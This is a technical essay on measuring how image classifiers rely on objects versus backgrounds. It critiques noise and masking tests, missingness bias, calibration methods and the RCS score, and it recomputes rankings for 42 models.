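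Experiments by Burgert and colleagues weaken the case for treating a noise test as a measure of texture use. That case relies on the common view that convolutional networks recognise objects mainly by texture, which would explain why noise hurts them. When the researchers smoothed away texture over the whole picture, a standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its original accuracy, compared with 28% when they broke up local shape. An EfficientNet kept 89% and 24%, respectively.

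Pixel noise damages texture, but it also damages the short edges and small parts that largely make up local shape. A drop in performance under noise may therefore come from lost texture or from lost local shape. The test is more sensitive to fine cues than to coarse ones, whether those cues are texture or shape.

Burgert and colleagues' results also suggest that few real networks rely on the colour of the sea alone, as the colour-reading classifier does. The standard ResNet-50 kept 92% of its accuracy on greyscale pictures, and in further tests networks classified almost nothing correctly when colour was the only cue left. A blurred horizon or the broad outline of a branch is a more realistic example of a background cue that survives the noise.

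Noise both obscures fine detail and adds grain. A blur removes fine detail without adding grain, so comparing the two can help separate these effects. Burgert and colleagues found that one Gaussian blur cut their texture measure to 35% of its original value and their shape measure to 66%. A tester could blur the pond in one copy of a picture and add noise to the pond in another, matching the loss of detail as closely as possible. If accuracy fell much further with noise, the grain would probably be responsible for the extra drop. Burgert and colleagues warn that filters leave artefacts of their own, so the match can't be perfect.

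### Why some models withstand noise better

How much noise a model tolerates depends on details that have no obvious connection with the object or background in an image. Kim and colleagues tested 1,174 pretrained models on ImageNet with and without added Gaussian noise, then compared pairs of models that differed in one design choice.

Patch size was one of the strongest factors in how well a model handled noise. A base-size vision transformer with patches 16 pixels wide rose from 862nd on clean images to 487th on noisy ones, and the same design with 32-pixel patches rose from 1,075th to 569th. Kim and colleagues prove that if the first layer acts as a smoothing filter, the noise energy it passes on shrinks with the square of the patch width, so doubling the width cuts that energy to a quarter.

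Input size mattered too. One transformer was more accurate on clean images 384 pixels wide (84.2%) than on those 224 pixels wide (81.8%), but under noise it was less accurate at 384 pixels (54.9%) than at 224 (60.9%).

Singla and colleagues found that larger patches also go with lower RCS: moving from 16 to 32 pixels reduced the average for the original vision transformers from 0.29 to 0.19. In the base-size pair, noise on the surroundings cost both versions about 5 points. Noise on the *object* cost the 16-pixel version 17.2 points and the 32-pixel version 13.0. The lower score thus comes from the second model's better tolerance of noise on the object. It may really use the object less, or its wide patches may simply average the grain away. (Whether the scoring formula can correct for such differences is a separate matter.)

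CLIP's transformers, which had the lowest RCS of all, are a harder case. Kim and colleagues blame preprocessing for these models' vulnerability to noise. Preprocessing divides the pixel values by a fixed number, and CLIP's number is smaller than the usual one for supervised vision transformers. This makes the upper bound on how far a pixel change can move the output up to 1.91 times as high. But the bound concerns the worst case, and training can offset the scaling by making the first layer's weights smaller. The scaling doesn't explain the low RCS either, because it applies equally to the object and its surroundings.

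A network's training affects its response to noise as much as its design does. Yin and colleagues found that adversarial training and training on noisy pictures both make networks less sensitive to high frequencies and somewhat more sensitive to the lowest ones. For ImageNet, they trained with noise levels drawn from 0 to 0.4, a range that includes the benchmark's 0.25. Because a network trained this way has had much practice with similar noise, it could do well in the test while relying on the surroundings as much as before. On small images, AutoAugment, an automatically chosen mix of image alterations, improved robustness to nearly all the disturbances they tried.

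The effect of adversarial training varies in the published scores. Noise on the object lowered the score of the robust ResNet-50 with $\epsilon = 3$ by 25.7 points, compared with 34.6 for the standard ResNet-50. But it lowered the score of the robust ResNet-18 with $\epsilon = 1$ by 47.4 points, compared with 37.2 for the standard ResNet-18.

Singla and colleagues' attempt to improve the score gives the clearest sign that familiarity with noise affects it. They trained new ResNet-50s on their dataset in four ways. One added noise outside the core mask during training. Another used no noise, but penalised the network when small changes to pixels outside the mask affected its loss.

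| Training | Core accuracy | RCS |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 52.0% | 0.62 |
| Penalty only | 54.4% | 0.63 |
| Noise only | 59.2% | 0.69 |
| Noise and penalty | 63.9% | 0.76 |

Most of the improvement appeared only when training included the kind of noise used in the test. The networks may have learned to ignore the surroundings, as intended, or to ignore the noise itself. A test with swapped backgrounds could show which.

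Even the ordinary network in this table, which was trained without data augmentation and had never seen the test images, has a higher RCS than any of the 42 pretrained models, including the ResNet-50 at 0.46. This fits Singla and colleagues' conjecture about the harm of heavy augmentation, but it fits equally well with the idea that augmentation and familiar images help a network tolerate noise on the object.

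### How noise reaches clean parts of the picture

Noise added only inside a mask can still affect the features a network computes outside it. If the noise covers the pond in a photo of a duck, for example, a convolutional network's overlapping filters carry some of it into the feature-map cells over the duck's neck.

Pooling, which combines neighbouring values into one, also spreads the effect of noise. Suppose a feature for duck necks has a value of 5 in four of the 49 cells in a ResNet's last grid and 0 elsewhere. The average used to compute the class score is 20/49, or about 0.41. If grain on the water produces a weak false response of 0.5 in 30 other cells, that average rises to about 0.71, even though the cells over the neck haven't changed.

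Max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in a small window, adds a bias of its own. If nine equal values each receive independent noise, the largest is on average about 1.5 standard deviations too high. Average pooling does not have this bias. When Kim and colleagues replaced the max pooling near the start of a ResNet-50 with average pooling, its accuracy rose from 27.3% to 43.1% on noisy pictures of aircraft and from 41.8% to 49.3% on noisy pictures of pets.

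A vision transformer combines patches by attention. For each patch, it assigns weights that add up to 1 across all the patches, then takes the weighted sum of their content. If a picture has two duck patches and eight water patches, all with equal weight, the duck has 20% of the total. If noise halves the weight of every water patch relative to the duck patches, the duck's share rises to 33%, so noise on the water strengthens the evidence from the duck.

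There is some evidence that this happens. Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, compared transformers with ResNets of similar size and accuracy that they had trained in exactly the same way. They took 10,000 images that both networks in a pair classified correctly, divided each into 196 patches, and corrupted a random selection with 15 types of natural disturbance at full strength. The table gives the share of images that the larger pair then got wrong:

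| Corrupted patches | ResNet-50 | DeiT-small | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 3.7% | 1.8% | 2.1 |
| 96 | 18.2% | 7.4% | 2.5 |
| 160 | 43.4% | 22.1% | 2.0 |
| 196 (all) | 49.8% | 38.9% | 1.3 |

The transformer's advantage is largest when part of the picture stays clean, as it does in every mask and noise test. A smaller pair of models shows the same pattern at 96 patches and above. Robustness to noise over a whole image therefore doesn't predict robustness to noise in one part of it, and the difference between the two depends on the architecture. However, this experiment scattered the patches at random, and its figures average over many disturbances besides Gaussian noise.

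Gu and colleagues' heatmaps suggested that the transformers gave less attention to corrupted patches on the object, while the ResNets treated corrupted patches as normal ones, which may explain their results. This evidence is weaker than the error rates because they had to use a different kind of heatmap for each family. If this explanation is right, the same noise tests different things in the two families. In a transformer, it acts rather like removing the patch, while in a ResNet it removes content and also feeds false signals into the rest of the computation.

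### Strength and area

When $\sigma$ is the same everywhere, a larger region receives more noise in total. The $\ell_2$ norm of the noise, the measure used for $\epsilon$ in $\ell_2$ adversarial training, grows with the square root of the region's area. If the background covers nine times as much of the picture as the object, the noise added to it has three times the norm.

Moayeri and colleagues repeated the RIVAL10 test with equal total noise, at eight levels from 25 to 200. They report in their supplementary material that the trends were "near identical". The differences between classes shrank slightly, and for one group of transformers, the DeiTs, birds now scored about the same as ships.

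Giving both regions the same total noise is also biased, because it concentrates the noise in the smaller region. In the same example, each object pixel would get noise three times as strong as each background pixel. But the two methods err in opposite directions and the trends hold under both, so area is unlikely to explain the broad differences between groups of models on RIVAL10.

Single classes are less stable. Singla and Feizi published 15 classes in which noise at $\sigma = 0.25$ did more damage on a spurious feature than on a core one. For nearly all of them, they also raised $\sigma$ on the core feature until the total noise was similar. Six examples show the percentage points of accuracy that a standard ResNet-50 lost:

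| Class | Spurious, $\sigma = 0.25$ | Core, $\sigma = 0.25$ | Core, similar total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wok | 46.2 | 1.5 | 3.1 |
| Ringlet (a butterfly) | 36.9 | 0.0 | 7.7 |
| House finch | 24.6 | 3.1 | 60.0 |
| Coucal (a bird) | 27.7 | 0.0 | 41.5 |
| Jacamar (a bird) | 21.5 | 0.0 | 38.5 |
| Bulbul (a bird) | 27.7 | 4.6 | 29.2 |

In the last four, the order reverses, though for the bulbul the margin is a single image out of 65. In the other 11 classes, noise in the spurious feature still did more damage. Singla and Feizi describe the trends as similar, which is fair for most of the classes. But someone testing whether the network relies on the house finch or on its surroundings would get opposite answers from two reasonable settings.

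The house finch result also changes sharply with noise strength alone. Raising $\sigma$ from 0.25 to 0.4 on both features increased both accuracy losses to 60.0 points, which removed a gap of more than 20 points. Accuracy often stays high until the noise reaches some level and then falls quickly, and that level differs between features, classes and models. For example, a standard network classified all the clean images of ostriches and triumphal arches correctly. With noise of $\sigma = 2$ on the spurious features, it still classified about 40% of the arches correctly but almost none of the ostriches.

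Testing at one noise level $\sigma$ can't establish a ranking of models. On RIVAL10, RFS rose with the noise level for transformers but hardly for ResNets, so the choice of level can change which family looks more reliant on backgrounds. Moayeri and colleagues suggest that transformers shift their attention away from a region as it gets noisier. Alternatively, weak noise may barely affect transformers wherever it is added, so differences between regions show up only at higher levels. Clipping may also contribute, since the strongest noise removes coarse cues that the weakest leaves intact. Publishing accuracy under foreground noise and under background noise across a range of levels would at least show where the curves cross.

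### Four models that improved under noise

EfficientNet-B4 is not the only model that gained accuracy from noise outside the core. Four of the 42 models on Salient ImageNet-1M did:

| Model | Clean accuracy | Change, noise outside core | Change, noise on core | RCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B4 | 87.2% | +3.98 | −4.85 | 0.33 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 88.1% | +3.12 | −16.28 | 0.52 |
| ResNet-34 | 84.7% | +0.43 | −39.69 | 0.57 |
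| Wide ResNet-50 | 93.1% | +0.27 | −11.68 | 0.47 |

The two larger gains amount to thousands of images, too many to be due to chance. They also matter for the ranking, because ResNet-34 has the highest RCS of all 42 models and ResNeXt-50 has the third highest.

The noise may have hidden misleading backgrounds in all four cases, as already suggested for EfficientNet-B4. It may also have made the object stand out, since the widened core mask leaves a clean patch roughly where the object is. Because all four models are convolutional, this second effect would have to come from how their filters respond to noise, not from attention, which could produce it in a transformer.

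The clean accuracies may be too low. EfficientNet-B4 scored below the smaller EfficientNet-B0 (89.5%), and ResNet-34 scored below the smaller ResNet-18 (85.4%), although larger versions usually do better. EfficientNet-B4 is designed for larger pictures than B0, for example, so a common input size could have put it at a disadvantage. That would explain a low clean accuracy, but not why adding noise raises it. Differences in training might explain the increase if some of the models had seen many heavily altered pictures and relatively few clean ones.

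All four seem unlikely to share a single cause, because they react so differently to noise on the object. Noise can also help when it falls on a *core* feature instead of the background. In Singla and Feizi's tests of a standard ResNet-50, such noise raised accuracy by 12.3 points for the titi, a monkey, and by 9.2 points for the class "projectile". Clean accuracy was below 60% for both classes, which left many errors that noise could correct.

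If misleading backgrounds explain the accuracy gain from background noise, the individual predictions that noise corrects should mostly be confusions between classes that share a background, such as a bird on a branch mistaken for a monkey. If accuracy on clean images is too low because of the input size, running each model at its intended size should shrink the gain. Adding the same noise to a random area of equal size would show whether the gain depends on keeping the object clean.

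## What happens when regions are blacked out, greyed or removed

Noise can leave a pond recognisable by its broad colour or blurred edges. Removing the pond eliminates those cues, but every pixel in an image needs a value, so the tester has to put something where the pond was, and the model responds to that as well.

### Why a pixel cannot simply be absent

Pixels can't be deleted from an image the way words can be deleted from a sentence, because an image classifier needs a complete grid of numbers, and a convolutional network applies its filters to every part of that grid. Setting a pixel to zero makes it black, and many real objects are black. Most networks also subtract the average colour of the training images first, which turns black into a strongly negative number. A region filled with the average grey does become zero after this subtraction, but a flat grey patch with a sharp edge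 is still visible to the network.

Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022), in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, separate three changes that happen together when a tester paints over part of a picture:

- The picture loses the content of the region.
- It gains the fill colour.
- It gains the outline of the mask.

Only the lost content is evidence of reliance. Missingness bias is the part of the result that comes from the colour and the outline.

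### Mazes and crossword puzzles

Singla and Feizi chose noise over black patches because they expected an effect of this kind. Jain, Salman and colleagues measured it in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022). They compared a ResNet-50 with ViT-S, a vision transformer of similar size, on 10,000 ImageNet images not used to train either model. They divided each image into 196 patches of 16 × 16 pixels and gradually removed them in random order, most important first, or least important first, using a ResNet-50's heatmap to rank importance. They painted the removed patches black for the ResNet but left them out of the input for the transformer, which a transformer allows.

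With half the patches removed at random, the ResNet's predictions were concentrated in a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. A photograph covered in black squares looks somewhat like a crossword. For one picture of a flatworm, the ResNet's predictions included crossword puzzle, jigsaw puzzle and cliff dwelling, depending on which patches were missing, while ViT-S predicted flatworm or something similar, such as sea slug. Once a quarter of the picture was black, the ResNet's predictions mostly had little to do with its original prediction.

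The ResNet's predictions also changed quickly when the patches that the heatmap ranked least important were blacked out first. If blacking out either a corner of the sky or the duck itself changes the prediction from duck to maze, neither result shows what the network was using. The heatmap may have ranked some of those patches incorrectly, but lost content alone wouldn't explain why so many of the wrong predictions were mazes and crosswords.

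Balasubramanian and Feizi averaged a ResNet-50's accuracy over all amounts of blacking out, from none of the picture to all of it. The average was 58% when the least important patches were blacked out first and 34% when the most important were blacked out first. Random order gave only 18%, although it should fall between the other two. The researchers explain that important patches tend to lie next to each other and form one black area, while random ones form a grid.

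Scattered squares are therefore close to a worst case, and blacking out a single pond should cause less distortion. Jain and colleagues also found a smaller bias with very large patches. The bias persisted when they used other colours, a random colour for each pixel, or irregular segments instead of squares. Blurring reduced it, but a person could still roughly tell what the blurred pictures showed, so blurring has the same weakness as noise.

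### Explanations no better than random ones

Many explanation methods depend on removing regions, so the bias affects them too. The popular method LIME blacks out random sets of patches (1,000 sets per picture in these experiments), records the class score each time, and fits a linear formula that predicts the score based on which patches are visible. LIME takes a patch's weight in the formula as its importance.

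Jain and colleagues ran LIME on the ResNet with eight different fill colours. The patches LIME ranked as most important overlapped between colours hardly more than randomly chosen patches would. The transformer's explanations agreed perfectly, but only because its masked patches were removed from the input, so the fill colour had no effect.

They then removed the top-ranked patches and counted how often the prediction changed. If an explanation is good, removing the patches it ranks highest should change the prediction quickly. They tried LIME's explanation for the network itself, one for a second copy trained from a different random start, one for the other architecture, and a random one. On the ResNet, removing patches by any of the four rankings changed the predictions at about the same rate. On the transformer, the network's own ranking changed them most, followed by the second copy's,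 while the ResNet's and the random one had little effect.

LIME's explanations of the ResNet may still be useful, because the check itself blacks out patches and the resulting bias may hide any difference between good and bad explanations. Whether or not the explanations are good, a tester learns very little from blacking out the region that matters if blacking out a random region of the same size changes the prediction as much.

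### Measuring the bias

Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, measure the bias by how far removal shifts a model's overall mix of answers. Let $p_k$ be the share of clean images that the model assigns to class $k$, and $q_k$ the share of altered images that it assigns to $k$. The bias is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two:

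$$\text{bias} = \sum_k q_k \ln\frac{q_k}{p_k}$$

It is 0 when the mix stays the same, and it grows as answers move into classes that the model rarely chose before.

As an example, take a model that sorts 100 brain scans into "tumour" and "healthy" and assigns 50 to each. After someone blacks out random patches, it assigns 20 to "tumour" and 80 to "healthy". The bias is

$$0.2\ln\frac{0.2}{0.5} + 0.8\ln\frac{0.8}{0.5} \approx -0.183 + 0.376 = 0.193$$

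With a split of 10 and 90, the bias would be 0.368. Jain and colleagues reported entropy instead, $H = -\sum_k q_k \ln q_k$, which falls as answers become concentrated in a few classes. If the clean answers are spread evenly over $K$ classes, the bias equals $\ln K - H$, so the two measures give the same information.

A low bias value doesn't show that removal was harmless, because the measure only compares the total number of predictions in each class. If all 50 tumour scans became "healthy" and all 50 healthy scans became "tumour", the totals would still be 50 and 50 and the bias 0, though every prediction had changed. A high value can also reflect real reliance on the tumour rather than an effect of the fill, since a model should predict "healthy" more often when the tumour has been removed. Sridhar and colleagues partly address this second problem by leaving the central patches alone,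 where tumours are most likely to be, and they still find the skew towards "healthy".

### What the outline gives away

Painting over an object can also leave it recognizable by its outline. A black shape with the outline of sunglasses still looks like sunglasses. If the model still answers "sunglasses", the tester may wrongly conclude that it was relying on the face around them.

Balasubramanian and Feizi tested whether a mask's outline reveals the class by comparing two masks on pictures that the model had classified correctly. One covered the object exactly. The other was the same mask cut into quarters, with each quarter moved to the opposite corner, which keeps the covered area and colour but destroys the outline. For sunglasses and obelisks, a ResNet-50 kept more of its accuracy under the intact black or grey mask than one would expect with the object gone. The mask's colour also helps,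 since obelisks are often grey. But colour can also cause errors. With the bird painted black, the network often mistook a prairie grouse for a black grouse, so it seemed to rely on the bird more than it did. The comparison is imperfect because the rearranged mask uncovers parts of the object.

A mask alone can reveal much about an image's class, as Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) showed in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*. They made heatmaps for the small images in CIFAR-10, turned them into black-and-white masks of the most important pixels, and trained a network on only the masks. It reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images.

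They split the information about the class $C$ in an altered image $x'$ into parts. Here $I$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, and $M$ is the mask:

$$I(x';C) = I(C;x'\mid M) + I(C;M) - I(C;M\mid x')$$

The term $I(C;x'\mid M)$ is the information about $C$ from the remaining pixels, which is what a tester wants to measure, and $I(C;M)$ is the information about $C$ from the mask. The last term is the information the mask would add for someone who already has the altered image. With a fixed fill colour, anyone can read the mask off the altered image, so the last term is zero and the total includes all of $I(C;M)$.

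In one example task, the class is whether an object is on the left or the right of the image. If a black patch covers the object, the patch's position still reveals the class, even though the remaining pixels don't. The altered image therefore carries the full one bit of information about the class, and a network trained on such images could be right every time.

The 80% figure is not an estimate for ordinary object masks, because a heatmap mask of scattered pixels can encode much more than an outline, and this network, unlike an ordinary classifier, had trained on masks. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (May 2026) still treats the leak as a problem and adds a separate test on ImageNet with a fill designed to hide the mask.

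### Dropping patches from a transformer

A vision transformer turns each patch into a token, a list of numbers that also encodes the patch's position. Its later layers accept any number of tokens, so a tester can delete the tokens for the pond and run the model on the rest, with no fill colour. If the edge of the pond cuts through a patch, Jain and colleagues drop the whole patch, so they remove slightly more than the mask covers. The remaining tokens keep their positions, so a coarse outline of the gap is still available to the model in principle.

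Convolutional networks can't drop tokens as vision transformers can, which makes it harder to rank the two kinds of model together. In their main experiments, Jain and colleagues covered parts of the image with black squares for the ResNet but dropped tokens for the transformer, so the gap between the models could come from the architecture or from the treatment. When they also tested ViT-S with black squares, it still showed far less bias than the ResNet, though more than with dropped tokens. So the architectures do differ, but a ranking that drops tokens for some models and paints over pixels for others would exaggerate the difference.

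### Retraining on masked images

If black patches are a problem because they are unfamiliar to the network, one can train it on images that contain them. ROAR ("remove and retrain") trains new copies of a network on images with pixels removed and tests those copies. When Jain and colleagues retrained their ResNet with half the patches blacked out, its predictions became much more stable. Retraining hardly changed the transformer with dropped tokens, which suggests that it had little bias to fix.

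The drawback of retraining is that the results describe a different network. Suppose the original recognised ducks by their shape alone. A new copy trained on images with the duck blacked out has to learn from the pond, and will probably do well. That would show that ponds are informative, but not that the original used them. The new copy can also learn to use the outline of the mask, the leak that Rong and colleagues describe.

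### Masking inside a convolutional network

Balasubramanian and Feizi's remedy, layer masking, approximates dropping tokens as closely as a convolutional network allows. The method passes the mask through each layer along with the image. Before applying each filter, it fills a thin strip inside the masked region with averages of the neighbouring values to avoid a sharp edge. It then marks which outputs depend on visible pixels and discards the others. At the end, the network averages over the visible cells only.

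Layer masking restored the expected order for a plain ResNet-50. Average accuracy was 70% when the least important patches were removed first, 58% when patches were removed at random and 48% when the most important were removed first. Of the three methods, layer masking also gave the lowest accuracy when the mask covered the object exactly and the highest when the mask was broken up, as expected if less information leaks through the mask's outline.

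It isn't the best choice for every model, though. The table gives average accuracy for random patches under three ways of removing them:

| Model | Black | Grey | Layer masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 18% | 24% | 58% |
| ResNet-50 with heavy augmentation | 65% | 72% | 61% |
| EfficientNet | 25% | 66% | 56% |

EfficientNet was trained on pictures with grey areas pasted over them, which is often part of heavy augmentation. It looks nearly three times as robust as the plain ResNet-50 under grey patches, but slightly less robust under layer masking. The pictures and networks are the same in both tests, so the ranking depends on how regions are removed. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to rank models by removing regions.

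### Painting in something plausible

Inpainting fills the hole with invented content that matches the rest of the picture, so the result looks like an ordinary photograph. Balasubramanian and Feizi object that the fill can bring back what the tester removed, since the most likely fill for a dog's missing snout is another snout. They don't measure how often this happens. *Noise or Signal* (2020) notes that advanced inpainting can be slow and inaccurate when the hole is large, as it is for many ImageNet objects. Replacing the whole background would leave an even larger hole.

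*Corner Cases* shows how hard the results are to interpret. Its pipeline widened each object's mask to avoid leftover edges, then inpainted the hole, but the images still contained cues that helped models predict the original class. Those cues may be real context, such as water, or traces of the object that the inpainting left or recreated.

Rong and colleagues used a much simpler fill, setting each missing pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours plus a little noise, which makes the mask harder to detect. They then ranked eight heatmap methods twice, once by removing the most important pixels first and once by removing the least important first. The correlation between the two rankings was about 0 with a fixed fill colour and about 0.6 with the new fill. These rankings are of heatmap methods, not classifiers, but they show that changing the fill alone can change a ranking.

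### Correcting the outputs

Sridhar and colleagues leave both the picture and the network alone and correct the scores that come out. Their method, MCal, takes the list of class scores $z$ for an altered image and replaces it with

$$R(z) = Wz + b$$

Training adjusts the matrix $W$ and the vector $b$ so that the corrected scores for the altered image give the same answer as the network gave for the clean image. The training problem is convex, so every local minimum is a global minimum. Fitting a separate correction for each amount of removal gave the best results.

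In tests on eight medical datasets (three of images, two of exam questions and three of tabular records), MCal often reduced missingness bias more than retraining or changes to the architecture did, without harming accuracy. The researchers conclude that the bias is often a superficial artefact of the outputs, not a deep flaw in what the network has extracted from the input.

That may hold for the models they tested, but all their image results come from one vision transformer, ViT-B/16, the kind of network that missing patches affect least. ImageNet would also be harder, because with 1,000 classes $W$ and $b$ contain about a million numbers, and Sridhar and colleagues warn that the correction can overfit when there are many classes.

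MCal's training target is a bigger concern for a test of reliance. MCal learns to reproduce the classifier's answer on the clean image, whatever made the answer change, so it can hide real reliance. For example, a hypothetical classifier chooses between "ship" and "truck" by adding up points, and answers "ship" when the total is above 2. A hull adds 1 point and water adds 3, so ships at sea score 4 and trucks on a road score 0. A tester blacks out the surroundings in 50 pictures of each. The ships now score 1 and the classifier calls them all trucks, which correctly shows that it needs the water.

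A correction trained on these pictures only has to add 1.5 points. Ships then score 2.5 and trucks 1.5, and every answer matches the one for the clean image. The measured bias falls from 0.69 to 0, so the test no longer detects the reliance on water, although the classifier hasn't changed.

MCal can't hide all of a network's real reliance in this way. If the hull added no points, ships and trucks would both score 0 without their surroundings, and no correction could separate their scores. Sridhar and colleagues also train MCal on images with randomly chosen patches removed, so it mostly learns the average effect of missing patches. But some of those patches contain water, so that average includes part of the real reliance. Running MCal on a network with a planted cue, where the true reliance is known, would show how much it hides.

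### Grey backgrounds on RIVAL10

Besides adding noise to regions, Moayeri and colleagues removed them, using RIVAL10's hand-drawn object outlines to turn the whole background grey. Accuracy fell most for robust ResNets and for SimCLR, a ResNet that learned its features without labels by matching altered versions of the same picture, while transformers lost little accuracy.

This fits the noise test, in which robust ResNets had the lowest foreground sensitivity and transformers scored high under the strongest noise. But a network that handles unfamiliar pixels poorly would do badly in both tests, so their agreement is weaker support than it seems. The DeiT transformers also had an advantage because they were trained with heavy augmentation, which Balasubramanian and Feizi credit with making DeiTs more robust to missing regions than plain vision transformers.

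In a more informative follow-up experiment, Moayeri and colleagues kept each network's features fixed and trained a new final layer on the grey-background pictures. Only the transformers' features supported high accuracy. A new final layer can make any correction that MCal can, so if greying had merely skewed the ResNets' outputs, retraining that layer should have corrected them. The problem therefore lay in the ResNets' features. Either the grey disturbed the features that describe the object, or those features had depended on the background all along, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

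### Removing the object on Hard ImageNet

The opposite test is to remove the object and check whether the model still predicts its class. *Hard ImageNet* (Moayeri, Singla and Feizi, 2022) collected hand-drawn object outlines for the 15 classes that RCS leaves out because all five of their labelled features are spurious. These classes include ski, snorkel, hockey puck, balance beam and howler monkey, and the objects tend to be small and off-centre.

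Each object was removed in three ways: by greying its exact shape, by greying the rectangle around it, and by covering that rectangle with a piece of the neighbouring background. Greying the rectangle hides the object's outline. Covering it with background also avoids the grey, but adds more context, such as extra snow where the skis were.

A small DeiT named the missing object more than half the time under all three. Results for two other networks, the transformer Swin and the convolutional VGG16, show the same pattern. RIVAL10 pictures, with their original 20 ImageNet classes, serve as the comparison:

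| Network and pictures | Unaltered | Shape greyed | Rectangle greyed | Rectangle tiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin, Hard ImageNet | 80.6% | 61.2% | 60.0% | 59.3% |
| Swin, RIVAL10 | 87.0% | 30.1% | 25.2% | 18.5% |
| VGG16, Hard ImageNet | 71.8% | 46.6% | 41.4% | 42.9% |
| VGG16, RIVAL10 | 76.7% | 6.9% | 3.0% | 3.4% |

Hiding the outline lowers Swin's accuracy on Hard ImageNet by about one point and VGG16's by about five, so the outline can't explain most of the accuracy that remains after the object is removed. A shift in predictions towards mazes and crosswords can't explain it either, because that would lower accuracy. Accuracy that survives the removal of an object is therefore better evidence of spurious feature reliance than accuracy that falls when the background is removed. It shows that the surroundings are often enough to identify these classes, but the model may still use the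 skis when they are visible. A classifier that must pick one of 1,000 classes for a snowy slope with a skier may also have no better option than "ski".

Comparing the networks with each other is riskier. On Hard ImageNet, Swin keeps about three quarters of its accuracy when the object's shape is greyed out, and VGG16 keeps about two thirds. Swin may rely more on the surroundings, or the grey patch may disturb VGG16 more. Greying an equally large area of background while leaving the object visible would show how much accuracy each network loses to the patch itself.

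## How the scoring formula changes the ranking of models

Noise and grey patches both disturb some networks more than others, but the resulting errors in RCS do not always change the ranking. If every model's RCS were 0.1 too low, or half what it should be, the order would still be right. Two models end up in the wrong order only when their errors differ by more than their true scores do. A standard ResNet-50 has an RCS of 0.46 and DeiT-B/16 has 0.22, so they are in the wrong order only if error raised the ResNet's score relative to DeiT's by more than 0.24. Swin-T and Swin-S, two sizes of the same transformer, are only 0.01 apart, so a much smaller difference in error could swap them.

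Errors that depend on the type of model distort the ranking most, because they shift the scores of a whole family of models together. If grain disrupts convolutional filters but has little effect on transformers, averaging over more models won't remove the error.

An error that lowers every model's accuracy equally can change their scores by different amounts. Suppose noise around the object lowers every model's core accuracy by one percentage point through a side effect unrelated to reliance. Adding that point back raises ResNet-50's RCS from 0.46 to 0.49 and DeiT-B/16's from 0.22 to 0.31. DeiT-B/16's score changes more because the formula divides by the largest possible gap, which is smaller for that model.

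### A ceiling that models cannot reach

RCS calculates the largest possible gap by assuming that a model's accuracy under noise could reach 100%, which is unrealistic for most models. The robust ResNet-50 trained with $\epsilon = 3$ has a core accuracy of 76.9% and a spurious accuracy of 56.3%. To get a perfect RCS at the same average, it would need a core accuracy of 100%, but it classifies only 82.0% of the images correctly without noise. Adding noise around the objects would have to make it classify all of the remaining 18% correctly.

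A natural fix is to use each model's clean accuracy $a$ as the ceiling. Singla and colleagues report only RCS. The revised scores below, and the ranks and averages based on them, are new calculations from the table of 42 models in their appendix.

As in the derivation of RCS, we hold the average $\bar a$ of core accuracy $a_C$ and spurious accuracy $a_S$ fixed and widen the gap between them until one reaches its limit.

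- If $a_C + a_S \ge a$, core accuracy reaches $a$ first. Then $a_S = 2\bar a - a$, and the largest gap is $2(a - \bar a)$.
- If $a_C + a_S < a$, spurious accuracy reaches 0 first, and the largest gap is $2\bar a$.

Now write $d_C = a - a_C$ for the drop from noise outside the core and $d_S = a - a_S$ for the drop from noise on the core. The actual gap $a_C - a_S$ equals $d_S - d_C$, and in the first case the largest gap $2(a - \bar a)$ equals $d_S + d_C$. So

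$$\text{revised score} = \frac{d_S - d_C}{d_S + d_C}$$

This applies to 41 of the 42 models. The exception is ViT-T/16, whose two noisy accuracies add up to 48.5%, less than its clean accuracy of 61.1%.

The revised score depends only on the ratio of the drop caused by noise on the object to the drop caused by noise elsewhere. It is 0 when the two drops are equal, 0.6 when the first is four times as large as the second, and 1 when only noise on the object causes a drop.

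In a hypothetical example, two models both classify 90% of clean images correctly, and both lose four times as much accuracy from noise on the object as from noise elsewhere. The fragile model loses 40 points from noise on the object and 10 from noise elsewhere, while the robust model loses 4 and 1. Both have a revised score of 0.6, but the fragile model has an RCS of 0.43 and the robust one has an RCS of 0.12.

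This is awkward, since the division in RCS was supposed to stop noise robustness from affecting the score. The reason is visible in the divisor. When the average noisy accuracy is at least one half, one can write

$$\text{RCS} = \frac{d_S - d_C}{d_S + d_C + 2(1-a)}$$

The extra term is twice the model's error rate on clean images. It matters little when the drops are large, but makes up most of the "possible" gap when they are small. DeiT-B/16's drops add up to 5.3 points and twice its clean error rate is 8.5, so most of its gap comes from images it gets wrong even when they are clean. For the standard ResNet-50, the figures are 42.4 and 15.6.

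### Models that change places

The table compares the two scores for nine models, with ranks among all 42 in brackets. The four models that gained accuracy from noise outside the core have the top four revised ranks, but the reasons for this give little information about the models.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Drop, noise outside core | Drop, noise on core | RCS | Revised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
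| ResNet-50 | 92.2% | 7.8 | 34.6 | 0.46 (11th) | 0.63 (15th) |
| Robust ResNet-50, $\epsilon = 3$ | 82.0% | 5.1 | 25.7 | 0.31 (22nd) | 0.67 (12th) |
| ResNet-18 | 85.4% | 6.7 | 37.2 | 0.42 (14th) | 0.69 (11th) |
| Robust ResNet-18, $\epsilon = 3$ | 80.8% | 8.0 | 32.8 | 0.31 (20th) | 0.61 (19th) |
| DeiT-B/16 | 95.8% | 1.1 | 4.1 | 0.22 (32nd) | 0.57 (23rd) |
| Swin-S | 93.6% | 0.5 | 4.4 | 0.22 (31st) | 0.81 (9th) |
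| ViT-T/16 | 61.1% | 24.3 | 49.3 | 0.52 (4th) | 0.52 (35th) |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 76.6% | 7.3 | 17.7 | 0.14 (41st) | 0.42 (40th) |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 73.1% | 7.7 | 17.3 | 0.12 (42nd) | 0.38 (42nd) |

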